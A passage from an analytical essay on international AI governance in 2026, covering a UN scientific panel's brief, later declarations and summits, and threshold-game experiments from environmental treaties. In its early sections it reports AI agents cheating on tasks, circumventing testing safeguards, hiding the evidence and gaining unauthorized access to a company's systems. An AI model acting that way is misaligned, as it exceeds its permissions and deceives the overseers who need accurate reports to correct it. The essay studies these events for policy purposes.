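The Panel also separated its account of the incident from its discussion of how the same mechanisms might work in more capable future systems. This was a good choice, because a sceptical government can accept that the agents hid their cheating without accepting that later agents will escape human control.

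The press release blurred this distinction. Its headline said that key risk factors for loss of control had come together, and its text said that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", a phrase that reporters repeated widely.

The brief reviews practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options and makes no recommendations, but the news agency dpa-AFX ran the headline *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. The headline was partly understandable, because the press release quoted a Panel member, Qinghua Lu, saying "We need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". Most ministers will probably learn about the brief through the press, so the Panel needs to word its press releases as carefully as its briefs.

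The Panel labelled the text an "advance unedited version" and promised to post updates. Guterres encouraged experts from frontier developers and safety institutes to engage with it. Outside review after publication is better than none, but governments have already heard the conclusions by then.

### Blaming the model or the company

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, dispute the Panel's description of the breach as misalignment. They argue that the system did what its makers had built it to do. The makers had given agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and left the rules weak, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. On this view, the breach was a familiar failure of secure design and oversight, and calling it misalignment shifts the blame from a company to a machine.

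They also object to the brief's language. The Panel explained that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour and do not imply a humanlike mind. But it also wrote that agents "willingly" risked getting no reward to benefit the group. Tucker and his co-authors reply that the agents' written exchanges show only which outputs were plausible given their training and the situation.

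The critics are right about "willingly", but the Panel's main argument does not depend on that word. Investigators can observe that agents got around a barrier and hid the evidence, whatever they believe about machine minds. The two accounts of the cause are also closer than the critics suggest. A system can do what its training rewarded and still act against its users' intentions, and the Panel traced the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment".

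A more serious disagreement concerns the remedy. Tucker and colleagues think liability for corporate misbehaviour already gives governments enough reason to act, without appealing to contested forecasts of catastrophe. The Panel discussed liability but saw difficulties in proving causation, defining reasonable care and covering losses too large for one firm. The critics have the better argument on the Hugging Face breach, since the victim and the responsible company are both known. Liability would help less with a disaster that no company could pay for, because a court can only award damages afterwards.

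Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues warn in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (2026) that investigators who focus on the models' behaviour may end up helping the company defend itself. They list inquiries by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general, and the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida. Some of these bodies can demand internal documents, so they may learn more than the UN Panel could about what managers knew.

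### Calls for an international institution

Finland and Norway led a declaration on frontier AI at the start of the General Assembly's high-level week. Reports differ on whether 20 or 22 countries backed it at first. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) lists Canada, Germany, Ireland, South Africa and Turkey among the first backers. The signatories asked UN members to explore creating an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". By November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed.

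This was much more ambitious than what governments had announced in February. At that month's AI summit in Delhi, 86 countries signed a statement that favoured voluntary, industry-led measures and a deeper understanding of security questions (Free Malaysia Today, *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI*, 2026). By September, a smaller group wanted to explore an institution that could check what developers and governments were doing. But the signatories of the September text may have wanted stronger oversight all along and found a better moment to ask for it.

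The September signatories gave as their reason that capable AI systems had recently been "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". The UN Panel's brief described the same events, but it came out on 21 September and the declaration followed within about a day. Governments rarely agree on a text that quickly, so the brief is unlikely to have caused the declaration. The July report may have prepared some signatories to take the incident seriously.

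On 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, called for an international body to set containment standards and keep a registry of serious security incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), which relays a Reuters story. They wanted the registry to become public eventually. They also wanted companies to begin by isolating frontier models from outside networks, under independent oversight, because they considered voluntary promises insufficient.

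The letter made the kind of recommendation that the UN Panel avoids in order to stay out of politics, as Bengio had told governments in June. Scientists may sign such a letter in a personal capacity, and many of the signatories had no connection with the Panel. But when the Panel's co-chair publicly demands a new institution three weeks after its brief, officials who dislike the demand have an excuse to dismiss the brief too.

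The letter did not immediately persuade the European Union, whose technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had told Reuters a few days earlier that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems. She may be right about the Union's legal powers, but European law cannot by itself require a laboratory in California to report an accident to Kenya.

### The Paris Call

French President Emmanuel Macron gathered about 50 participants, in person and by video, on 9 November. The meeting ended with the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety and security. Its first signatories are listed in Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), from a statement by the Canadian prime minister's office:

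- **Leaders of six countries:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway.
- **Heads of ten companies:** Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia.
- **Four civil society organisations:** AI Safety Connect, Ifri, LawZero and SaferAI.

OpenAI and Hugging Face, the two companies in the summer's breach, signed the declaration. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The US Treasury secretary and the leaders of Japan and Britain attended the meeting. Two weeks later Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders among the signatories.

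ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account of the promises. Governments, developers and researchers promised to build a common framework for testing advanced models, using the work of the network of government institutes. The tests will cover loss of control and whether models can help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Results that are not sensitive will be published in standard formats in one public repository. The participants also promised to improve early warnings and reports of serious incidents, and to study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation.

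Companies promised to disclose their models' known capabilities, limits and risks, let qualified independent experts test them, and build ways to shut the models down. Governments promised secure channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who is responsible for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm. The promise of clearer rules addresses some of what the critics of the UN Panel's brief wanted.

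If the signatories keep these promises, outside experts will have much better evidence than the UN Panel had in July. But the Call is not binding, and the French presidency's communiqué gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a law and technology centre at the University of Ottawa, does not object to the text, but he told Global News in *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that it will not work without regulators to follow it up, because voluntary standards have failed before. Macron later argued that companies should have to accept the principles for access to markets, which would give the Call some force if enough large markets agreed.

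The UN Panel's report may have strengthened the commitments in the Paris Call, but it did not start the process that led to them. The Call closely matches the Panel's findings. In July the Panel criticised the lack of external verification of developers' thresholds, and in November developers promised to allow outside tests. Bengio also attended the meeting. But France presented the meeting as a continuation of talks between political leaders and AI companies at the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June, two weeks before the Panel's report.

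### Bridgetown

Guterres and Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, hosted the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety on 23 November. In Goldberg's *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said the summit arose from concern about incidents in which AI models had hacked into websites and taken actions "not aligned with the goals that human beings have given them". He also said that 135 countries had mentioned AI in their General Assembly speeches that September, up from about 50 the year before.

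Guterres opened the summit by asking states to develop "within the next year" a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, "backed by independent and credible oversight", as quoted in The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). At the close, speaking for both hosts, he called on states "to begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework", as dpa-AFX reported.

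The opening request had a deadline and specified oversight, but the closing call, as quoted, was only for talks to start. A government could satisfy that call by attending one meeting. Berliner Zeitung reports that the closing appeal also included the one-year request, so the hosts may not have abandoned the deadline. Still, delegates who want to move slowly will quote the weaker sentence.

The organisers never planned a negotiated outcome, as Gill explained beforehand in Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*, so governments had not bargained the request down during the day. The summit was meant only to open discussion of the Secretary-General's proposal, which he described as neither a treaty nor a regulation. The proposed framework would help countries build their own safety infrastructure, and many have very little. Rich countries have about 500 incident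 response teams, while low-income countries have six.

Mottley wanted firmer terms, saying that an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacks a bank in Barbados, and that her government should be able, as a condition of purchase, to switch off the AI systems it buys. Like Macron's idea, this would use buyers' power over developers and not require agreement on the probability of catastrophe. Barbados is too small a market to insist on such terms alone, but a group of countries buying together might succeed.

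The summit took place alongside the UN Panel's second meeting, according to WAM's *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026). Language was one topic on which the Panel's work fitted the summit's agenda. A Panel paper stressed the value of testing models in local languages, and a Panel member, Vukosi Marivate, said that models perform markedly worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles. WAM (2026) reported that Guterres, in his opening speech, also wanted countries to be able to test AI safety in their local contexts. A country without a frontier laboratory can act on this finding by testing models in its own languages.

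The hosts' closing declaration was a political appeal without firm funding. Guterres hoped for about $3 billion in initial pledges to a fund that would help countries build expertise, but the declaration named no donors. He was due to leave office at the end of December and said he would advise his successor to pay special attention to the control of AI, according to Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi”*.

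### Washington's own agreements

The American government took a different position. In February Michael Kratsios, who led its delegation in Delhi, said "We totally reject global governance of AI". In September President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, so the breach had evidently not changed the government's position.

A week after that speech, Trump signed the White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It has no formal means of enforcement. Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk had called that month for slower development, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wanted to press on.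 Given that disagreement, an accord that all their companies could sign was unlikely to demand much from any of them.

The accord also continued an existing policy. In June Trump had ordered federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme giving the government up to 30 days' access to frontier models before release. The order rejected mandatory licensing, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article from GCSP, a Swiss security policy centre. External auditors may be useful, but adding them to a voluntary scheme looks like adaptation.

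The United States and China also began to discuss shared AI dangers before the UN Panel published anything. In May the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that the two governments would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. On 25 September the United States announced a US–China channel for AI incidents and a broader dialogue, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The summer's breach may help explain why the governments wanted a channel for incidents.

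Scientific advice played no visible part in either agreement. It may have helped indirectly, since Chinese and Western scientists had discussed red lines for years and both governments employ technical advisers. In the arms control case that Adler studied, one could trace an argument about missile shields from the experts to the treaty. No one has yet traced a comparable argument to the US–China channel.

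### Testing for learning

None of the main decisions of 2026 clearly counts as learning from a finding by the UN Panel.

| Date | Event | What changed | Connection with the UN Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–7 July | Global Dialogue | Many countries joined the debate for the first time | The Panel was due to present its report there |
| About 21 September | Finnish and Norwegian declaration | Signatories wanted to explore an institution for standards and verification | Cited the same kind of incident at almost the same time as the brief |
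| 25 September | US–China channel | A way to communicate about incidents | None visible |
| 29 September | White House accord | Companies accepted voluntary controls and auditors | None visible |
| 9 November | Paris Call | Companies promised outside tests and incident reports | Bengio attended, but the talks began before the report |
| 23 November | Bridgetown summit | Hosts asked states to discuss a framework | The Panel met alongside, and its work on languages fitted the agenda |

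The breach is the best explanation for the timing. Governments cited such incidents in the September declaration, and Gill gave them as the reason for Bridgetown. A break-in at a real company is also easier for a minister to understand than a paragraph about control methods. But the breach cannot explain the Évian talks, the American order on testing or Bessent's announcement, which all came before anyone outside the companies knew about it.

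Warnings from company leaders probably mattered too. Guterres cited them in his opening speech at Bridgetown, and they made it harder for governments to dismiss the danger as outsiders' speculation. The warnings are not independent of the breach, since some of these companies had to explain their own agents' behaviour that summer.

Great-power politics best explains which countries stayed out. Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Call, and neither is known to have made a commitment at Bridgetown. They preferred to deal with each other directly, through a channel that other countries cannot inspect and do not control. A shared scientific assessment was not enough to persuade them to accept an institution that might check their laboratories.

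The UN Panel's most distinctive contribution was its explanation of why agents had broken into a company. The Panel argued that training had produced the behaviour, so better security alone would not solve the problem. If governments accepted this and changed their goals as a result, Ernst Haas would call it learning. There are a few hints that some officials have accepted it. Gill spoke of AI actions that conflict with human goals, and the Paris signatories want to test for loss of control. But Gill coordinates the Panel's secretariat, so his remark is weak evidence that the idea has spread, and governments were already discussing loss of control before the Panel existed.

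The Panel's findings will go to the Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to Legit.ng's *As AI agents evolve, UN panel calls for stronger safety measures*. Delegates who blame the breach on careless security can ask for audits, containment standards and liability. Those who accept the Panel's explanation will also have to ask whether governments should have a say in how companies train their agents. No agreement from 2026 is known to require such government involvement.

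## Whether agreement on the science must come before action

Governments signed the declarations of 2026 while experts still disagreed about how likely a catastrophe was and what would bring it about. Governments that act early rely on weak evidence, but if they wait for strong evidence, they may act too late. Specialists call this the evidence dilemma. In its preliminary report, released in July 2026, the UN Panel judged the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable".

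One answer is that shared knowledge has to come first. Velasco and colleagues argue that without a solid scientific foundation, attempts to make AI benefit the public are liable to be "torn down and rebuilt". Pouget and colleagues made a stronger claim, that shared scientific understanding had been a "precondition for progress" on climate change and biodiversity (quoted in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals by Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025).

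The other answer is to act and learn at the same time. "Do not wait", Guterres told governments when he launched the UN Panel's report, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). He argued that the longer AI develops without common rules, the less influence governments and the public have over the results. His argument is as much about power as about evidence, because a rule is harder to impose once companies and their customers have made plans that assume it won't exist. He also said that "the science is here", so he thought governments already knew enough to begin.

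If the first answer is right, strong treaties should follow scientific agreement and rarely come before it. Four environmental problems allow a rough test.

### Ozone, acid rain, climate and forests

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. In the Vienna Convention of March 1985, governments at first agreed only to cooperate on research. Two months later British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. Nobody had predicted the hole, and some researchers blamed winds or the solar cycle.

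Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, while the cause of the Antarctic ozone hole was still unclear. It required them to halve their consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the delegates had deliberately not considered the hole because of this uncertainty. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of more than 100 scientists, reported that CFCs were the main cause of the hole and that ozone had thinned over northern countries too. Within weeks DuPont, the largest producer, announced that it would stop making CFCs, and in 1990 governments agreed to phase them out completely.

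When governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol in 1987, most specialists already accepted the basic chemistry of ozone depletion and expected continued CFC emissions to cause more skin cancer around the world. They had not yet confirmed that ozone loss had begun or that CFCs were responsible. Governments took a first step based on the accepted theory, then a much larger one after measurements confirmed the loss and its cause.

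European governments dealt with acid rain in a similar order. From the late 1960s, Swedish and Norwegian scientists blamed foreign power stations for killing fish in their lakes, and British officials disputed it. A monitoring programme in the 1970s measured how far sulphur travelled. In 1979 governments signed a convention that committed them to research and cooperation but set no targets for cutting emissions. West Germany, which had resisted limits, changed sides in 1982 after reports that its own forests were dying. In 1985, 21 states agreed to cut their sulphur emissions by 30% from 1980 levels, though Britain, Poland and the United States stayed out. The 30% target was a round number that did not come from ecological research. Governments did not replace it until 1994, when they set a different target for each country based on how much acid the soils and lakes downwind could absorb.

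In climate policy, by contrast, the IPCC's assessments became steadily firmer, but binding commitments remained limited. Velasco and colleagues credit the assessments with making the 1992 climate convention possible, and by 2021 the IPCC called human influence on the climate "unequivocal". The convention set no binding limits on emissions, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 bound only richer countries, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each government choose its own target. Governments do not always meet even their procedural duties. New national plans were due in February 2025, but only 57 of the 194 parties had submitted one by September, according to Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026).

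There is no binding global treaty on forests. By the 1992 Rio summit, surveys by the UN's food agency had shown for decades roughly how much forest was disappearing, and nobody seriously doubted that farming, logging and new roads were clearing it. Yet governments at the summit could agree only on a statement of principles with "non-legally binding" in its title.

| | Governments accepted binding cuts | Governments accepted weak limits or none |
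|---|---|---|
| **Important science still in dispute** | Ozone, 1987; acid rain, 1985 | Ozone, 1985; acid rain, 1979 |
| **Broad scientific agreement** | Ozone, 1990; acid rain, 1994 | Climate; forests (extent and causes) |

Every cell of the table has an entry, so agreement among scientists was neither necessary for binding cuts nor enough to produce them. Four well-known cases cannot show how often each outcome happens, but they refute the claim that full consensus is a precondition. In both successful cases, however, governments had jointly funded research for years before they accepted a limit.

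Consensus can achieve little when it threatens powerful interests. For example, more than 400 experts worked on an agricultural assessment between 2005 and 2008 and criticised industrial farming in their reports. Velasco and colleagues call the work rigorous, but the United States, Canada and Australia rejected the final assessment.

### Which knowledge matters

The political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov suspected that researchers were asking too general a question about science and treaties. In a 2003 article, *Knowledge, Power, and Interests in Environmental Regime Formation*, he separated knowledge of a problem's extent, causes and consequences, and compared ozone depletion with deforestation. He found that reliable knowledge of cross-border consequences mattered most in forming treaties, and that the other kinds made little difference.

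His explanation is that governments need to know how much a problem abroad will harm them before they can work out what a treaty is worth. A tonne of CFCs thins the ozone over everyone, whichever country releases it. Forest loss plainly harms people nearby, through floods and eroded soil. Its extent and causes were well documented, but governments had much less reliable information about the harm to other countries.

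With so few cases, it is hard to separate the effect of scientific knowledge from that of economic interests. Countries with large forests had strong economic reasons to refuse a treaty, and may have refused one whatever the scientific evidence. Scientists have also documented the cross-border harm from climate change in great detail, yet governments have still done too little. Such knowledge therefore seems necessary for strong treaties but not sufficient. Cost explains much of the difference between the responses to ozone depletion and climate change. Substitutes for CFCs were within reach and a few companies made most of the gases, whereas almost every industry burned fossil fuels.

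Dimitrov's finding suggests that assessors of frontier AI may be working on the less persuasive part of the problem. Most of the UN Panel's discussion of loss of control concerns extent (what agents have done) and causes (how training produced it). A finance minister in a country without a frontier laboratory would probably learn more from an estimate of what an American or Chinese AI agent could do to her country's banks, and how soon her officials would hear about it. That estimate could be made without settling whether misaligned goals or poor security would be the cause of an attack.

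### The threshold game

Climate negotiators hoped that fear of a dangerous threshold would persuade countries to cooperate. In a 2012 PNAS article, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg showed when that hope is reasonable.

Suppose ten states can each make an effort to avoid a disaster, at a cost of 1 per unit, and each loses 20 if their total effort falls short of a danger point. If everyone knows that the danger point is 100 and each state gives 10, the disaster does not happen. A state that gave less would save at most 10 and lose 20, so none has a reason to cheat. Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe". Giving nothing is also stable, because a state acting alone would have to give 100 to avoid losing 20. The states therefore have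 to coordinate, and a treaty can help them do that.

Now suppose that the danger point could be anywhere from 50 to 150, with equal chances. Within that range, one more unit of effort lowers the probability of disaster by one in a hundred. For each state this is worth

20 × 1/100 = 0.2

The unit returns 2 to the group of ten but only 0.2 to the state that pays 1 for it. Whatever the others do, each state does best by giving nothing, so none gives and each loses 20. If each gave 15, the total would reach 150 and all would be safe. A compromise of 10 each does not help, because each state would still face an even chance of losing 20 and on average would be no better off than if nobody had given anything.

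Barrett and Dannenberg tested this with people playing for real money. They varied whether players knew the location of the threshold and whether they knew the size of the loss. Uncertainty about the size did little harm to cooperation, while uncertainty about the location made it collapse.

Their follow-up experiment tested how precise the science has to be. As Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) describe it in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, each group had ten players, who could each buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and up to ten at €1. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each player. If the group bought too few chips in total, each player lost €15. Before buying, players proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding. Ten groups played each of the five versions.

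The middle column below is calculated from those payoffs. For instance, when the threshold lies somewhere in a range 20 chips wide, an additional expensive chip saves its buyer about €0.75 (€15/20) and earns the €0.05 that every chip pays.

| What players knew about the threshold | Value to the buyer of one more €1 chip within the range | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05, if it is the chip that completes the total | 8 of 10 |
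| Between 145 and 155 | About €1.55 | 4 of 10 |
| Between 140 and 160 | About €0.80 | None |
| Between 135 and 165 | About €0.55 | None |
| Between 100 and 200 | About €0.20 | None |

Cooperation failed as soon as a chip was worth less to its buyer than it cost. Barrett and Dannenberg had predicted a "dividing line" of this kind in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. This means better science may change nothing for a long time. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 would be a great scientific achievement, but it did not save a single group in this experiment.

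Hurlstone and colleagues then made the game more realistic by letting the science improve halfway through. They put 240 people into groups of six and gave each person $40. Over ten rounds, players could pay $0, $2 or $4 into a common account, and they lost 90% of their remaining money if the account ended below the threshold. At first they knew only that the threshold lay between $0 and $240. In the sixth round, some groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed this range. A warning that put the threshold between $84 and $156 did not prevent cooperation from failing. One that put it between $108 and $132 helped, though not reliably. By then some groups may have fallen too far behind to reach the threshold.

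In experiments like these, players facing an uncertain threshold tend to pledge less than the target they propose and then give less than they pledged. Even so, Hurlstone and colleagues note that an uncertain threshold produces more cooperation than no threshold. According to *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*, some studies find that groups do worse when they know nothing about where the threshold might lie than when they know the probabilities, while others find no significant difference.

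### How far the game resembles AI

Governments face something like the second version of the game. Many of them accept that a sufficiently capable AI system could be dangerous, but nobody can say how capable it would have to be. A country that slows its developers bears the whole burden of a benefit that every country shares. Based on the game, we would expect governments to make grand joint statements but show little restraint, which fairly describes most of the AI summits.

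In other respects the analogy is too pessimistic. The danger point in the game is fixed and players can only guess where it is, while AI developers can move theirs by building better safeguards. Frontier AI also has far fewer important players. Suppose two states bore the whole loss of 200 from the worked example, 100 each. With the danger point between 50 and 150, one more unit of effort would be worth 1 to the state that made it, which is exactly what it cost. The United States and China together have about 90% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, according to figures in the United Nations report, so an agreement between them would cover most of the problem.

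The size of the possible loss also matters more than it did in the laboratory. If each of the ten states would lose 150 instead of 20, one more unit within the range would be worth 1.5 to the state giving it, and restraint could be worthwhile even though nobody knew where the danger point lay. A government that seriously expects extinction therefore has a selfish reason to hold back. But a government that sees only a one-in-ten chance that any danger point exists would value the same unit at 0.15. Everyone in the experiments was told the rules and believed them, whereas governments disagree about whether the game describes their situation.

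Cooperation on AI is harder than in the game in at least two ways. First, contributions in the game add up, so a generous player can make up for a stingy one. A careful American company cannot make up for a reckless one elsewhere, because one dangerous system may be enough to cause a disaster. Second, no player in the experiments gained power over the others by being the last to contribute. A state that expects a military advantage from being ahead in AI may prefer to lead despite the risk than to be safe without a lead, and more precise science would not remove that motive.

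The Montreal Protocol on ozone suggests a way around the problem, since it did not depend on anyone knowing a threshold. The American government's analysts expected the health benefits of cutting CFCs to far exceed the costs, so the United States had reason to act even if few others did. The protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. In the worked example, a penalty of more than 0.8 for each unit that a state withheld would make giving worthwhile even with the wide range. Scholefield and colleagues review a similar proposal for AI, in which an international organisation would certify countries that met its standards, and certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with the rest. The largest markets would have to take part, but scientists would not have to locate the danger first.

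### Rules that can start before the experts agree

The mildest option is to require companies to produce evidence. Rival groups of experts can all support this requirement because each expects the results to prove it right. European governments took a similar approach to acid rain, paying for shared monitoring before they had agreed on any emissions cuts.

Tests that would change anyone's mind are hard to design. The researcher Luca Righetti, whose argument Scholefield and colleagues summarise, points out that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. He suggests starting from the evidence that would persuade policymakers to pause development, such as a randomised trial with non-experts, and working back to a practical test. The laboratory trial with 153 novices, described earlier, was a test of this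 kind, but it was too small to persuade either side.

Righetti assumes governments will have to show that a model is dangerous. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, like the scientists who drew up the Beijing red lines, would instead make developers provide "affirmative evidence of safety", as is common in other high-risk industries. They concede that developers cannot yet explain how their systems reach conclusions, and would accept broader risk assessments in the meantime. The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is weak, because it then decides the outcome. It seems reasonable to put it on developers for costly releases of the most capable models, since they hold most of the information.

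**Incident reporting** needs even less agreement. Officials can define an incident by its damage, such as a break-in or a death, and leave the cause to investigators. The UN Panel notes that providers of high-risk AI systems in the European Union will have to report serious incidents, and that the OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology already keep independent databases. Wider reporting would also produce the knowledge of cross-border consequences that Dimitrov found important.

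But raw counts can mislead. Finke cites a database that lists 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. A rise in such figures could mean more dangerous models, more users or more diligent reporting. A year with few incidents is also weak evidence of safety, because current models may be a poor guide to the next generation. Reports would be more useful if they recorded how widely people used each system and included near misses.

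Governments can also agree in advance on a **trigger**, an observable event that sets off stricter duties. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which developers of models above a compute threshold would have to accept audits of those models and of their own information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. Governments could sign such a treaty without first agreeing that any particular model is dangerous, as long as they agreed on who would decide that later.

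The level of the trigger is itself in dispute. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review range from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. One proposal would also prohibit training above 2.5 × 10^25 operations, a level that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had already passed in 2024. Disagreement over the level matters much less for audits than for a prohibition.

Triggers may also help people cooperate. In one experiment that Hurlstone and colleagues describe, groups that had to reach an intermediate target halfway through were modestly more likely to reach the final one. A treaty could similarly set dated milestones, such as a common test by one year and a first joint audit by the next. José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas recommend a similar approach for a framework convention, a treaty that begins with general duties and adds detailed protocols later. They want governments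 to list the protocols at the start, with timetables for negotiating them. The timetables matter because governments can spend decades talking under a framework convention, as the climate convention shows.

Under the most demanding design, governments set limits first and lift them only after reaching scientific consensus. Finke imagines an agreement that caps the computing power for training an AI system and sets conditions for raising the cap. He compares it with the Vienna Convention, under which governments researched ozone before they limited anything. He thinks AI moves too fast for that order, so the limits should start at once and research should establish when to relax them.

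His survey of earlier agreements, from the Biological Weapons Convention to the Paris Agreement, found little to copy. None of them specified conditions under which the whole treaty would end because it had achieved its purpose. Most dealt only with a state that wanted to leave. Finke therefore compares several possible conditions himself:

- **A fixed date** is easy to verify, but it says nothing about whether the risk has fallen, and developers could spend the waiting time preparing to race.
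- **A period without incidents** can be checked, but someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident on purpose.
- **Progress in preparedness**, which an expert council might judge, comes closest to measuring the risk, but the experts may be more or less cautious than the governments they advise.

He recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not accept them, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A state could withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, which is about the shortest time anyone has taken so far to build a frontier data centre.

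The plan is careful, but if extending the limits requires agreement, a government that wants them to end can refuse every condition and wait. A better default would keep the limits for the two extra years unless most parties voted to lift them. Governments would dislike losing control, and some would not sign.

Finke also assumes that the signatories already regard AI as a danger comparable to nuclear war in the 1960s. Governments could therefore adopt his design without agreeing on where the danger begins, but they would still need to agree on how bad the outcome could be, and at present they do not.

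### Objections to acting early

An early alarm may be false. In the 1980s, acid rain appeared to be killing Germany's forests, but most of the trees recovered or had never been in mortal danger. Cutting power stations' sulphur emissions under the acid rain treaties was still worthwhile, because sulphur acidified lakes and damaged people's lungs. Some AI measures, such as better security and honest test records, would likewise be useful even if no model ever escapes control. A long halt to development would have few such benefits and could delay medicines, so it needs much stronger evidence. Repeated false alarms would also make officials less willing to respond to a real one.

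Early rules may also stay in force after the reasons for them have gone. The Montreal Protocol dealt with this unusually well by requiring its members to review the limits against new scientific assessments at least every four years from 1990. A qualified two-thirds majority could then tighten limits on chemicals already covered without a new treaty. An AI agreement could use the same method and also let a majority loosen limits. Expiry dates are a cruder protection because they remove good rules along with bad ones. Finke records that the New START treaty on nuclear weapons has now expired, after Russia had already suspended its participation.

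Large companies may benefit from early rules, because they can afford auditors and lawyers and small rivals cannot. That is a good reason to limit expensive duties to developers that spend very large sums on training, and to fund public testing laboratories that smaller companies can use. Between countries, by contrast, a cap on training compute could help those behind catch up with the leader. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. The leader would therefore have to be worried enough to give up part of its advantage, or receive something in return. The Montreal Protocol let developing countries delay their duties by ten years, and from 1990 richer countries paid into a fund to help them comply.

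A fourth objection is that nobody knows whether any of these designs would work. The UN Panel found that evidence of the real-world effectiveness of AI governance instruments "remains thin". Waiting will not produce that evidence, because people can only study rules that governments have tried. Governments could introduce duties in stages, or vary them between countries, and compare the results. They could then easily drop a reporting rule that had revealed nothing after three years.

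### Which decisions need consensus

The amount of agreement that governments need depends on what they want to do.

| Decision | What governments must agree on | What they can leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Require tests, records and incident reports | Severe harm is plausible; common definitions | How likely the harm is, when it might come and what would cause it |
| Audit models above a trigger and pause some of them | How to measure the trigger, who decides and who carries the burden of proof | Whether a typical model above the trigger is dangerous |
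| Cap or halt development across borders | The loss could be very large and would cross borders; how to check compliance; what would lift the limit | Exactly where the danger begins, if the limit leaves a wide margin |
| Let development continue until just short of the danger | Where the danger begins, within a narrow range | How large the loss would be, beyond the fact that it is worth avoiding |

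Velasco and colleagues are right that rules without a shared foundation can be unstable. The third decision in particular would not survive a change of government in Washington or Beijing unless both countries believed in the danger. But experts already agree enough for the first decision, and the second is more a diplomatic problem than a scientific one, because it depends mainly on whether states trust an auditor.

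The last decision requires the most precise science. Governments may make it by default, because it is what happens if every developer continues until someone proves that the next model is too dangerous. In the experiments, players could cooperate on that basis only when they knew almost exactly where the threshold was, and no one can locate the threshold for frontier AI that precisely.
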